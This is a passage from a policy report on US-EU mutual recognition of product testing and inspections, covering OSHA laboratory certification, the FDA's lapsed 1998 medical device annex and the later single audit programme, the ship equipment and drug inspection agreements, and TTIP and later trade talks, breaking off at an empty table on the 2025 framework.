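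OSHA also denied that its system was a trade barrier, since the same requirement applied to American and foreign products and several of its recognised laboratories had headquarters or facilities abroad. It accused the EU of being more closed, because a foreign certifier had to set itself up in Europe before it could certify anything there. That claim was too broad, since American bodies could already certify for the EU under the telecoms annexes, but it was reasonable for other products.

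The Commission argued that since American makers could sell in Europe without outside approval, fairness required the same access for European makers in the US. OSHA rejected this, replying that one country's choice of a lighter system does not oblige others to copy it. That reply is hard to fault as a matter of safety law. It also means that the EU gave up its bargaining position in 1973, when it let makers from anywhere sell electrical goods on their own declaration of compliance.

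Not all American manufacturers wanted the change either. According to EC&M's trade press report *NEMA Position on SDoC Endorsed by OSHA*, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association praised the refusal and called the laboratory programme efficient and cost-effective. Its members' products were already approved, so a requirement that slowed foreign competitors did not hurt them.

European industry still wanted mutual recognition in 2023. That May, Orgalim (2023), a federation of European technology companies, called for a new mutual recognition agreement on machinery and electrical equipment, and expected "limited, but significant" benefits. ZVEI (2023), the German electrical industry's trade association, was less hopeful. It said such an agreement would only partly improve access because the technical rules would still differ. Its other proposals included a single mark for all NRTLs,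 which would show that a certifier meets OSHA's requirements.

A foreign laboratory can still obtain NRTL status without a treaty. In July 2025 OSHA recognised Japan Electrical Safety & Environment Technology Laboratories, according to PolicyRisk's *OSHA Welcomes Japanese Lab to American Safety Testing Club* (2025), a summary of the official notice. Laboratories apply directly to OSHA, whose own staff carry out the on-site review.

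## Medical devices after 1998

The FDA went much further with European testing bodies than OSHA did. It trained their auditors, inspected factories alongside them and cleared some of them to inspect alone, but the annex on medical devices never came into operation. The FDA has since obtained part of what the annex was meant to provide through a shared audit programme with Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan.

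### Who checks a medical device

In the US, the FDA does most of the checking itself. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most Class II (medium-risk) devices send it a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, which requires the maker to show that they are safe and effective. FDA investigators also inspect factories to check that they follow a federal quality rule, which covers how companies design products, control production and handle complaints.

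In the EU, private companies do most of this work. The maker of a low-risk device can usually declare for itself that the device meets the legal requirements. For anything riskier, the maker hires a notified body, which audits its quality system, examines the design of the riskiest devices and issues a certificate. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can take a bad device off the market, but they do not normally approve devices before sale. In the 1990s, EU law required a device to be safe and perform as its maker intended, but the maker did not have to show effectiveness in the FDA's sense.

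Consumer groups distrusted a system in which device makers pay their own examiners. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD, 2001) argued that private companies and public regulators were unlikely to do equivalent work because their interests were so different. It cited a 1996 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The report found that the European system was too new for a meaningful comparison with the FDA, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA reviewers were more comprehensive than those for the European bodies.

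### What the annex covered

Under the annex, a German maker of X-ray systems could have hired one European body for both markets. Its auditors would have inspected the factory against both the FDA's quality rule and the European one. They would also have reviewed the maker's 510(k) against American requirements and sent their evaluation to the FDA, which would have decided whether to allow the product on the US market. American bodies could do the equivalent work for exporters to Europe. The two sides also planned an alert system to tell each other about confirmed problems, corrective actions and recalls.

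The annex's limits on high-risk devices applied only to product reviews, which initially covered 42 Class II devices, according to The Gray Sheet's *U.S./EU Device MRA to Include 42 Class II Devices Initially*. European auditors could inspect factories making devices of any class, except in vitro diagnostics (tests on blood and other samples), according to FDA's *Third Party Inspections* (2003). A European body could therefore have audited a pacemaker factory for the FDA, but the FDA itself would have reviewed the pacemaker.

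The FDA put the annex into American law as Part 26 of its regulations, which took effect on 7 December 1998. In the final rule notice, *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the FDA answered 14 commenters and made no substantive changes. It said the deal became possible once the Europeans accepted that the FDA must keep the final decision on premarket notifications. The agreement gave companies no rights, so a manufacturer could not use it to force the FDA to accept a European report. The FDA said that it expected to endorse most reports but could reach a different conclusion, and that the rule "may or may not" replace some of its own inspections.

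The FDA also protected its authority from trade officials. The Office of the US Trade Representative normally voted for the US in the Joint Committee, but it signed a memorandum that left all matters within the FDA's authority to the FDA. TACD noted that the other American regulators in the agreement had no such memorandum. One commenter wanted each finding of equivalence for a foreign body to expire after three to five years unless the FDA renewed it. The FDA agreed that it should re-examine these findings but refused to set an expiry date.

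### Five years of preparation

The two sides could start full operation only when each had listed a substantial number of testing bodies. The three-year transition was due to end in December 2001, but neither side was ready to list any by then. On 30 November the Joint Committee extended the transition by 24 months. Clinica's *Two-year delay for EU-US MRA (mutual recognition agreement)?* described a series of delays and disputes over the preparatory work before the extension.

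Before listing a European body, the FDA had to confirm that the body met its criteria, train the body's auditors and watch them at work. The figures below come from *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report the FDA wrote with NIST and the Commission, and from the *FY 03 CDRH Annual Report*, by the FDA's centre for devices.

| Stage | European bodies working for the FDA | American bodies working for the EU |
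|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | None confirmed or listed | None listed |
| December 2002 | Two confirmed; six joint audits and two independent inspections in the past year | The FDA was asking them for more information |
| Fifth year of the transition | Seven confirmed, four cleared to inspect alone, none listed | Seven had passed a check of their documents, one had carried out an audit with the FDA watching, none listed |

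The FDA confirmed its first European body, the British company SGS Yarsley, in January 2002, more than three years after the transition began. In March, according to The Gray Sheet's *U.S./EU MRA* (2002), the agency expected to confirm three more within a month. It confirmed only one more that year, TÜV Product Service of Germany, in late July. In June the FDA sponsored courses in London on two of the harder parts of its quality rule, design control and the validation of production processes. One auditor from a European body attended, along with two officials from national authorities.

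The extension ran out in December 2003. There seems to have been no formal decision to end the annex. In its annual report, published in mid-2004, the device centre still described the training and observation of auditors as work to be continued, and the 2006 Code of Federal Regulations still contained the rules for the joint preparatory work. Correia de Brito and colleagues date the annex's end to 2003 and cite a 2012 Commission newsletter, according to which ordinary cooperation between the regulators had superseded it.

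### Why the annex lapsed

Lack of money and staff probably did the most damage. The FDA admitted in 1998 that its budget had no extra money for the agreement. It planned to absorb the start-up costs, partly by making already scheduled inspections joint ones. *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality* (Dickinson, 1997), a column in a device industry magazine, reported an official estimate that the work would take up to 50 full-time staff from a field organisation with 1,100 investigators. TACD cited an estimate that just one part of the agreement would cost the American side more than $10 million.

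The device makers' association expected the agreement to save American taxpayers millions of dollars a year, but the FDA had to spend money on it years before it could save any. The agency also had more urgent work, as its device centre's two main objectives for fiscal 2003 were to carry out a new user-fee law and to meet the goals of the centre's own strategic plan.

The FDA's caution is harder to judge. Dickinson reported that its enforcement staff disliked the agreement and feared that its loose wording left too much room for interpretation. They had lost a tighter draft after Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, complained to President Clinton about obstruction by unnamed American agencies. Some also feared for their jobs, and a senior enforcement official told Dickinson that only "a major public health disaster" would persuade Congress to keep investigators whom European inspectors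 had replaced. But Holston, the deputy commissioner, could not imagine a future FDA without such an agreement. The agency moved slowly, but it let four European bodies inspect on their own, which OSHA never allowed.

Disclosure rules were another reason for caution. Americans can request FDA inspection reports under the Freedom of Information Act, while European authorities treated theirs as confidential. Dickinson reported that this dispute nearly ended the talks before the EU gave way. Even then, nobody had settled how Americans would find out that a European inspection had taken place and that they could request a report.

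The American bodies were no further along than the European ones, so the FDA's doubts about Europe cannot fully explain the delay. FDA staff went to Brussels in September 2002, almost four years into the transition, to discuss what the EU expected of American bodies. Two months later the agency was still asking those bodies about basics such as their legal status and staff qualifications. American exporters could already get certificates from European notified bodies, and many had worked with them for years, so few had reason to complain.

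Differences between the two systems made the work larger and slower. European auditors had to learn a separate American quality rule, and the FDA had to examine how each national authority supervised its bodies. Correia de Brito and colleagues also point to differences in attitudes to risk and in how much each side would pay to reduce it. The EU's agreement with Canada ran into similar trouble over medical devices, because Canada wanted control over the European bodies. In 2004 the Commission concluded from its experience that "political agreements cannot guarantee their implementation" when an independent agency has to carry them out.

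TACD's objection was serious but probably had the least effect on the outcome. TACD called the annex a way of privatising public duties by the back door, and predicted that makers would shop around for the most lenient body. The FDA replied to similar comments in 1998 that it would assess each body rigorously, keep the final decision and publish the file behind each finding, apart from confidential material. The annex never operated, so there is no evidence of whether makers would have shopped around, though a French breast implant scandal later made the worry harder to dismiss. The US government had no objection in principle to private reviewers, since the FDA was already testing them domestically on 510(k) applications.

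### One audit for several regulators

In October 2002, during the extension, Congress went further and told the FDA to accredit private inspectors itself. Under this voluntary programme, makers of Class II and III devices who met certain conditions could choose an accredited inspector, though the FDA could still inspect them. The agency received 23 applications for accreditation in fiscal 2003, so there was no shortage of inspectors.

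Few makers used accredited inspections. GAO (2008) counted five inspections by accredited organisations under this programme between March 2004, when the FDA first cleared one to inspect alone, and January 2008. In an update that May, GAO (2008) counted four at foreign factories. Makers probably avoided these inspections because they had to pay for them, while routine FDA inspections were free, and a bad report could prompt an FDA visit either way. European makers would have faced much the same choice under the annex, so it might have attracted few users even if it had opened.

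Meanwhile, the regulators were working on common audit methods. The US, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia had founded the Global Harmonization Task Force in 1992, with separate groups on quality systems and on how to audit them. Its successor, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, began work in 2011. One result was the Medical Device Single Audit Program. *Improving Regulatory Cooperation Between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and the EU* (Lutter and Zorn, 2016) describes its pilot, which applied a common audit standard so that regulators could use their inspectors more efficiently. The program began full operation in 2017.

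The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US jointly assess and recognise the private auditing organisations. Each maker chooses and pays one of them. Over a three-year cycle, the auditors check the factory against ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and against the extra requirements of each country where the maker sells. They write one report, and each regulator decides how to use it. The FDA accepts the report in place of its own routine inspection. It still sends investigators when it suspects a problem, when it wants to check that a maker has fixed one, and when approval of a high-risk device requires an inspection.

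Makers also have a reason to pay for audits this time, because Canada has required a certificate from the programme since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. A company that sells there can use the same audit to avoid a routine FDA visit.

The FDA kept the final decision under both the 1998 annex and the single audit programme, so that alone cannot explain why the programme works and the annex did not. It did make both arrangements possible, because a regulator that can still refuse a product risks less by relying on someone else's audit. But under the annex, a maker would have paid for a European product review without knowing whether the FDA would accept it. In the single audit programme, the regulators share only the factory audit, not product approval. They also do not have to balance one side's gains against the other's, as the Americans and Europeans did when each waited for a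 substantial number of bodies on both lists.

The EU has taken part only as an official observer. Its 2020 guidance lets notified bodies take the programme's reports into account in their regular surveillance audits, but the reports do not replace the audits that EU law requires. Full membership would be awkward because EU law assigns audits of a maker to its notified body, and public authorities do few routine inspections that a shared report could replace. Several of the auditing organisations are also notified bodies, so a maker can often have one company cover both systems in a combined visit.

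It is hard to say how many FDA inspections the programme has replaced. Lutter, a former FDA deputy commissioner, and Zorn found that the agency published a lot about its agreements with foreign regulators but nothing meaningful about its progress in carrying them out. The device centre now publishes a yearly assessment of its harmonisation work, but the latest, FDA's *CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment for FY2025*, omits some details to protect information that the agency shares with other regulators.

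The underlying rules have since moved closer together. On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its 1996 quality rule with ISO 13485. The European version is a harmonised standard under the EU's device regulation, so makers on both sides, including those whose devices contain AI, now work mainly from the same text. The FDA added a few requirements of its own, for example on labelling and complaint records. A European auditor training to work for the FDA today would have far less to learn than one who attended the London courses in 2002.

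The FDA kept its inspections when it adopted ISO 13485. It issues no certificates for the standard, and a manufacturer that holds one from a European notified body is still subject to FDA inspection. The notified body's audit can replace a routine FDA inspection only if the body is also recognised as an auditing organisation by the programme and did the audit under the programme's rules.

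## Ship equipment and drug factory inspections, 2004 to 2019

While the annexes on electrical goods and medical devices were failing, American and European officials negotiated a separate agreement on ship equipment. It took effect on 1 July 2004 and still operates. A working agreement on drug factory inspections took much longer. The two sides replaced the 1998 annex on these inspections in 2017, and the new one covered every EU country's inspections for human medicines by July 2019.

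### One set of rules for ship equipment

Ships on international voyages must carry safety equipment that meets the conventions of the International Maritime Organisation (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The EU wrote these requirements into a 1996 directive, and the US Coast Guard wrote them into its own regulations. Makers of liferafts and compasses were therefore designing to nearly the same rules and paying for two approvals. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) cites industry estimates that Coast Guard approval for parts of life-saving appliances cost €50,000 or more and took up to two years. For equipment that needs realistic trials, such as systems for evacuating a whole ship, the cost could pass €1 million. The Commission called these figures anecdotal.

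The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed an agreement in December 1998, and talks began the following year. According to USTR's own history, *U.S. - E.U. Marine Equipment Agreement*, it worked with the Coast Guard to compare the two sets of rules product by product. The Commission hired a consultant to check the Coast Guard's analysis. A product was listed only if its technical requirements, tests and approval procedures were identical, or comparable enough to achieve the aims of both sides' rules.

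The first list had 43 products: 11 for life-saving, 12 for fire protection and 20 for navigation. Some entries were narrow. The list covered rigid liferafts but not their emergency packs, and fire doors only if their windows were no larger than 645 square centimetres.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 April 2004* (2004) contains the treaty text, which requires the importing side to accept, without further checks, a certificate that the exporter's body has issued under the exporter's own rules. The 1998 agreement had expressly excluded this. The Commission described the new agreement as the first on goods in which the EU accepted another country's requirements as equivalent to its own.

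The Coast Guard writes and enforces the American rules and is the only American body that can issue the certificates, though private laboratories do tests for it. In Europe, private notified bodies issue them. For example, a German company that makes hand flares for lifeboats gets them certified by a notified body under the EU directive, then asks the same body for a US approval number. The body issues one from a set that the Coast Guard has allocated to it, and the flares can go on an American ship without any American test. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Mutual Recognition Agreements* explains that the Coast Guard still does not accept the EU mark alone on American ships. Its inspectors can therefore look for the US number, which they already know.

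European makers could avoid a slow and expensive approval, and American makers got easier access to a fleet of about 11,000 ships, about twice the size of the US fleet. The Coast Guard had also helped choose the products, so trade officials were not making promises for an agency that disagreed with them, as they had with OSHA.

The method left out products whose rules differed. The main gap was radio equipment, which the FCC regulated in the US under approval procedures that were not equivalent to the European ones. But the FCC was already accepting European certificates for telecoms equipment under the 1998 agreement, where European bodies tested against American rules. A traditional agreement could therefore cover radio equipment, although an enhanced one could not.

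### Keeping the list up to date

Because rules that are equivalent at signing can later diverge, each side must normally give 90 days' notice of a change. A joint committee then considers whether the product still belongs on the list. If the committee can't agree within 60 days, recognition stops for that product only. Language problems had contributed to the failure of the electrical safety annex, so this agreement lets each side write in its own language, and a recipient who needs a translation pays for it.

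The Commission considered whether a government might delay raising its safety standards for fear of losing recognition. It thought this very unlikely, because both sides remained free to set their own level of protection and both were committed to the IMO's rules. This reasoning is reasonable for shipping, where new requirements usually come from the IMO and reach both sides at once, but it would be weaker in a field where each government writes its own requirements.

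The list of ship equipment covered by the agreement has grown slowly. In 2003 the Commission counted about 50 more products as candidates and hoped to add some of them within a year or two, but the Coast Guard's history of the agreement shows no amendment until February 2019. After another amendment in 2023, the list stands at 73 products. The US has parallel agreements with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and with the UK. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much manufacturers have saved.

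### The Commission's change of policy

Commission staff judged traditional agreements unattainable in a paper of August 2004, a month after the ship equipment agreement took effect. The Commission came to prefer enhanced agreements.

The ship equipment agreement fitted the new policy, but it was too recent to be evidence that the policy worked. It was also unusual in that the IMO had already done most of the work of aligning the two sides' rules. In a field without such a body, a preference for enhanced agreements can mean waiting indefinitely for the rules to converge. Not many other governments followed the Commission's lead. In 2016 Correia de Brito and colleagues found that traditional agreements were still the most common kind between pairs of governments.

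### Why the 1998 drug annex stalled

The drug annex gave the FDA three years to decide which of the EU's 15 member states had inspection systems equivalent to its own. According to GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), by August 1999 the agency planned to study each country's laws and procedures, visit to see whether officials followed them, and then assess how well the inspectors examined factories. But it had not worked out how to apply the annex's roughly 30 criteria, or which features of its own system a foreign system had to share.

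The FDA estimated that the work would take about $10 million and 125 staff-years through the end of the first year of operation. GAO had reported in February that the FDA began planning the assessments only that January, about six months after the plan was due, because its staff were busy with other work on the agreement. The agency intended to make no final judgement on any country until the end of the three years, to treat them all alike. This was fair, but it meant that even a strong inspectorate would get no early benefit, and the FDA could not use the first results to win support for the rest.

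Both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates medicines regulation in the EU, have said the annex was "never fully implemented". Meanwhile the EU grew to 28 members, which nearly doubled the number of countries to assess.

### What changed before 2017

In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to recognise inspections by a foreign authority that it found capable of meeting American requirements. The FDA could also share certain trade secrets from inspections with a foreign government without asking the company, if the government had shown that it could protect them and promised in writing to do so. The power to share trade secrets mattered because FDA reports usually reached other regulators with large parts blacked out, according to *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body.

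The FDA's workload had also changed. BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* reported that Europe had more than 1,000 registered drug plants and that the number in China, India and elsewhere was growing. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) says that American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same plant in the same year, even when it had a strong record.

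The two sides began working on a new arrangement in May 2014. In early 2017 they signed the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), which replaced the old annex.

| | 1998 annex | 2017 annex |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspectorate must show | Equivalence, on about 30 criteria | Capability (for the FDA) or equivalence (for the EU), on the same seven criteria |
| How the FDA checks | Its own document reviews and visits | Observes a European audit, then reviews documents |
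| When the FDA decides | For all countries at the end of three years | Country by country, by fixed dates |
| If resources run short | The FDA does what its resources allow | The annex ends if the FDA has not finished by July 2019 |

The new text lets each side use its own word for a satisfactory inspectorate, which avoided a legal argument of no practical importance. It also has one definition of good manufacturing practice instead of the old text's two.

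### How the FDA assessed an inspectorate

The EU already had a Joint Audit Programme, in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of a third to keep standards consistent. The FDA used these audits instead of organising its own. It first observed one in Sweden, where the auditors came from the UK and Norway. For each country, the assessment had four stages:

1. The auditors checked the inspectorate against 78 indicators, based on those of an international network of drug inspectorates to which the FDA also belongs. They also went with its inspectors to a drug factory and watched them work. The FDA had to have three months' notice so that it could send observers.
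2. The inspectorate sent the FDA the audit report, with any corrections it had made, and four of its own inspection reports. It added a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest, its procedures, the training records of the inspectors who wrote the reports, and a list of the factories it oversaw.
3. The FDA had the papers translated, and one of its two assessment teams then had 70 days to reach a decision. The seven criteria covered legal powers, conflicts of interest, handling of risk, oversight of factories, resources, trained inspectors, and the means to protect the public from bad drugs.
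4. If the FDA said yes, the inspectorate joined a public list. If it said no, it had to explain what the inspectorate should fix, and the EU could ask for a new assessment.

Either side can suspend its recognition of an inspectorate if it gives written reasons. Each inspectorate must also be audited every five or six years, and the FDA may observe the audit. The EU had only one authority to assess, the FDA. It audited the agency, compared the two sides' laws, and confirmed in June 2017 that FDA inspections were equivalent.

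The annex would start only once the FDA had assessed eight inspectorates, and it would end on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed them all, provided that the countries had sent their papers on time. American exporters also had a reason to want the assessments finished. Importers normally have to retest each batch of medicine that enters the EU. The annex waived this for medicines made and tested in the US, but only once the FDA had recognised every EU inspectorate for human medicines. The EU had once tried to link telecoms to electrical safety in a similar way, but it let the telecoms annexes start anyway.

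The FDA met every deadline, recognising eight inspectorates on 1 November 2017 and reaching 12 by March 2018, 14 by June and 20 by December. The dates in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) show that Slovakia's inspectorate was the last to be recognised, on 11 July 2019, four days before the annex would have ended.

All 28 inspectorates passed. The deadline may have made the FDA lenient, but the European audits had also given weak inspectorates a chance to correct their faults before they applied, which would produce a high pass rate too. The published record does not show how many needed corrections, so it is not enough to determine whether the FDA was lenient.

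### How many inspections the annex has replaced

Under the annex, accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. The FDA reads the European inspector's report and draws its own conclusions about the factory. It can ask for another inspection, reject a report that has serious gaps, or send its own staff. All the other drug inspection agreements that the National Academies examined rest mainly on certificates, which give the foreign inspectorate's verdict. Exchanging reports takes more work, but it lets a regulator rely on the other side's facts without accepting its judgement of them.

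In December 2019 Mark Abdoo, an FDA associate commissioner, published the first results in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*. He reported that the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU since November 2017 after reviewing European information. European inspectors had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. An FDA report on drug quality, quoted in the trade news item *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*, put the reduction in routine EU inspections at 25% for 2019. By October 2020 the FDA had received more than 200 European reports and deferred nearly as many inspections, according to *Update on US/EU MRA* (2021), an account of a conference by the data company Redica Systems.

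These savings are modest, and the FDA has set no target for how many European inspections it will rely on. A deferred inspection may still take place later. The figures also do not show how many of the freed inspectors went to riskier plants elsewhere, although moving them there was the main public health argument for the agreement.

The annex has also covered animal medicines since May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary inspectorates on 29 May 2026. The annex still does not cover vaccines or medicines made from human plasma. The FDA continues to do its own inspections before approving a drug, because these check the data in the drug's application as well as the factory.

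### Public inspectors and a shared overload

A common explanation for this success is that public inspectors were recognising other public inspectors, and that both sides had too many factories to watch elsewhere. This matters for AI because public AI evaluation institutes are the nearest parallel to the drug inspectorates.

Overload was certainly a motive for the 2017 annex, which lists reallocating inspectors among its purposes. But the FDA had given the same reason in 1999, when it told GAO that the old annex would let it send inspectors to countries without such agreements. The problem grew over the next 15 years, which probably made the agency more willing to spend money on solving it. Even so, the two sides were slow to share the work in third countries. Relying on each other's inspections there is optional under the annex, and EU authorities began to do so only in October 2025, case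 by case.

The inspectorates' public status helped them get the full reports, because Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with foreign governments. A private company could not have received the reports on the same terms. But public status does not explain the success by itself either, because the inspectorates in the failed annex were public too. It is also not always necessary, since the Coast Guard accepts certificates from private European bodies, as does the FCC for telecoms equipment.

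The 2012 law, the use of Europe's own audits and the fixed deadlines were all missing in 1998, and they explain more. They arrived within a few years of each other, so one case cannot show which mattered most. The law must have been important, because without it the FDA would have lacked clear authority to rely on foreign inspectors or to send them complete reports. The deadlines probably mattered too, because the FDA made no progress after promising good faith in 1998 but met all five dates once missing one could delay or end the agreement.

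The National Academies drew a different lesson, that medicines regulators should do most of the work of designing such agreements. Three members of its committee thought this did not go far enough, because trade negotiators would still be in charge. The two successes support the majority's view. Trade officials signed the 2017 annex and led the talks on ship equipment, but the FDA and the Coast Guard did the technical comparisons and decided what they could accept.

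## Trade negotiations from TTIP to the 2025 framework

The agreements on ship equipment and drug factories each covered one kind of product. Since 2013 the US and the EU have also tried three times to deal with product rules and checks in general trade negotiations: in the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), in a shorter round of talks between 2018 and 2020, and in the trade framework of August 2025. As of December 2026, none of the three seems to have led either side to accept a kind of certificate it had previously refused.

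### What each side wanted from TTIP

American and EU leaders called for the TTIP negotiations in June 2013. Tariffs between the two were already low on most goods, so economists expected much of the gain to come from reducing regulatory barriers. *This time it's different* (Chase and Pelkmans, 2015) cites studies estimating that differing technical rules and checks cost as much as a 15% to 72% tariff, depending on the sector. In one simulation for the Commission, 56% of TTIP's benefits came from halving those costs. But the economists assumed the halving, so the simulation is not evidence that negotiators could achieve it.

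Cars were the most prominent case. In the EU, a national authority must approve each car model before sale. In the US, makers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. The crash tests differ too. Chase and Pelkmans say that a company may have to crash over a hundred custom-made cars, at a cost of hundreds of millions of euros, to meet the other side's requirements. They say this makes it almost impossible for smaller French and Italian makers to sell in the US.

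The Commission proposed that each side accept the other's existing car rules where they gave equivalent protection, and that the two sides write future rules together through the United Nations forum on vehicle regulation. This went well beyond the 1998 agreement, which did not change either side's rules. NHTSA wanted evidence from real crashes, and it had a precedent for asking. In the 1990s the Transatlantic Business Dialogue had pressed for closer cooperation on car safety. NHTSA studied features such as how well side doors resisted a crash and found that European cars were less safe than American ones, and the initiative failed.

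For medical devices the EU asked for less. It wanted shared factory audits, compatible systems for identifying devices and a common format for applications, while each side kept its own approval. Lee-Makiyama, in *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector*, saw a strong case for going further. The US took 41% of the EU's device exports and supplied 65% of its imports, and 95% of the almost 25,000 European firms were small or medium-sized, with little capacity to handle a second set of rules. Lee-Makiyama also argued that regulators talking among themselves would never win enough political support, so a deal on devices had to be part of a larger bargain with other sectors. The single audit programme and the FDA's move to the international quality standard have weakened that argument, because both came about without a trade treaty.

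The two sides also disagreed about testing bodies in general. The EU wanted the treaty to require American authorities to accept European bodies' results. OSHA had shown that an agency could decline to carry out what trade officials had signed. The US preferred that each side rely on accreditation and treat foreign testing bodies no worse than its own. It had agreed to equal treatment in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade treaty it signed with eleven other countries in 2016 and later abandoned.

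Each proposal suited the side that made it. European laboratories could already apply to OSHA on the same terms as American ones, so European exporters would have gained little from equal treatment. American laboratories would have gained a lot, because a foreign body could certify for the EU only if it set up there or its government had an agreement with the EU. The US also had good reason to avoid a treaty-wide duty, since OSHA and the FCC act under their own statutes and trade negotiators can't promise what those agencies will decide. The two sides also meant somewhat different things by accreditation. Each EU country has a single national accreditor with public authority, while American accreditors are mostly private and compete with each other.

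### The 2015 crash-data study

Carmakers tried to supply the evidence NHTSA wanted. The American manufacturers' association commissioned a comparison from researchers at the University of Michigan and partners in Sweden, France and the UK. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues reported the results in 2015 in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*.

Americans and Europeans drive different distances on different roads and have different kinds of crash, so the researchers could not simply compare death rates. They used detailed crash records from the US, Germany, France and the UK, with estimates of impact severity and medical records of the injuries. After matching the definitions in these records, they built one statistical model of the risk of serious injury or death in cars made to American rules and another for cars made to European rules. They then applied both models to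 the same crashes, first a typical American mix and then a typical European one. Any remaining difference in risk should come mainly from the cars.

| Crash type | Mix of crashes | Risk in US cars | Risk in EU cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side | American | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side | European | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover | American | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover | European | 6.7% | 10.3% |

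These estimates, from the team's 2018 journal article, are the average predicted chance of serious injury or death for people in the crashes studied. European cars probably protected people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers. The researchers warned that the estimates were uncertain. They also studied some crash-avoidance features and found that European driver-side mirrors did better in lane changes, while American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see.

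The study did not lead to recognition because the case for recognition rested on equivalence, and the study found that each side's cars were safer in some types of crash. If the US had accepted European cars as they were, Americans buying them would probably have been safer in most crashes but less safe in rollovers. A regulator that sets a separate standard for each hazard, and has to answer for the rollover deaths, can't easily accept that trade-off, even if an economist might call it a good one.

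The study was also better evidence about cars than about rules, because many cars exceed the legal minimum. Such evidence goes out of date. NHTSA found European side protection worse in the 1990s, but by 2015 European cars seemed to do better in front and side crashes combined. A regulator that accepted foreign car rules based on one study would have to repeat the study as the cars and the rules changed.

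### Why the TTIP talks stopped

By June 2015, after nine rounds of talks, regulation was one of the more contentious parts of TTIP. Critics feared that cooperation would lower safety and environmental standards, and the negotiators disagreed about how each side should make its rules. The US asked the Commission to publish draft laws and respond to public comments. The Commission worried that this would undermine its right to initiate EU legislation, because member governments and members of the European Parliament would start arguing over a proposal before the Commission had formally made it.

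Chase, a former American diplomat who was then at the US Chamber of Commerce, and Pelkmans, an economist who also worked on the OECD paper, proposed letting companies petition for a finding that two sets of rules achieved the same result. The regulators on both sides would publish the evidence, hold hearings and report, but would not have to reach any particular outcome. Regulators would write their own agreements as annexes, and could suspend them at once if they lost confidence in the other side. The proposal was a serious response to the failures of 1998. But because it required no particular outcome, TTIP could have succeeded on these terms without either side recognising any of the other's car standards.

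The loudest public disputes over TTIP were about investment, food and public contracts. Many Europeans opposed special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments, and the US did not accept the EU's later proposal for a permanent investment court. The two sides were far apart over hormone-treated beef, chlorine-washed chicken and protected names such as feta. The EU also wanted its companies to be allowed to bid for more American public contracts, including state contracts. The last negotiating round took place in October 2016. Donald Trump won the presidential election the following month, and his administration did not resume the talks. In April 2019 EU governments declared the TTIP mandate obsolete.

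TTIP's collapse is weak evidence that the two sides could never have agreed on cars or testing bodies, because politics ended the whole negotiation while those parts were unfinished. But those parts had serious problems of their own, and a compromise on investor tribunals would not have given NHTSA the evidence it lacked or changed OSHA's legal duties.

The new annex on drug factory inspections survived because the US and EU could finish it separately from TTIP, which had effectively ended by the time they signed it. Including a sector in a large deal can prevent a nearly finished agreement from taking effect if the deal fails, even though Lee-Makiyama hoped it would help a difficult sector reach agreement.

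### The talks of 2018 to 2020

In July 2018 President Trump and Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker agreed to ease a tariff dispute and work on several trade matters, including regulation. The following April EU governments gave the Commission separate mandates to negotiate on industrial tariffs and conformity assessment. The conformity assessment mandate was narrower than TTIP and was meant to make it easier for companies to prove that their products met the other side's requirements. Both sides would have kept their own rules, as under the 1998 agreement, but the new agreement would have covered more sectors.

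In July 2019 the Commission marked the first anniversary of the Trump-Juncker statement with a 43-page report, in which it named regulatory cooperation the most fruitful of five lines of work. According to Agence Europe's *1 year after Trump Juncker statement EU wants to celebrate progress*, a Commission source said it had made more progress in one year than in four years of TTIP. But TTIP had made little progress, and the clearest regulatory success of that month, the FDA's recognition of the last European drug inspectorate, owed little to the new talks.

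The Commission proposed a draft text on conformity assessment, but the two sides never concluded an agreement. The US wanted the trade talks to cover farm products, which the EU's mandate excluded, and the talks took place under the threat of new American tariffs, especially on cars. The two sides did agree on a small package of tariff cuts in August 2020, best known for ending EU duties on American lobster.

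The idea of a wider agreement on testing survived. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a policy brief from the Brussels trade think-tank ECIPE, proposed extending the 1998 agreement to machinery and electrical equipment through the council, a forum the US and EU set up in 2021.

### What the August 2025 statement promised

President Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland on 27 July 2025, and the two sides set out its terms on 21 August. The deal was mainly an exchange on tariffs, in which the US would cap its duties on most European goods at 15% and the EU would remove its duties on American industrial goods. Parts of two of the 19 points in the Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) deal with recognition of rules and tests.

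| Subject | What the two sides wrote | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
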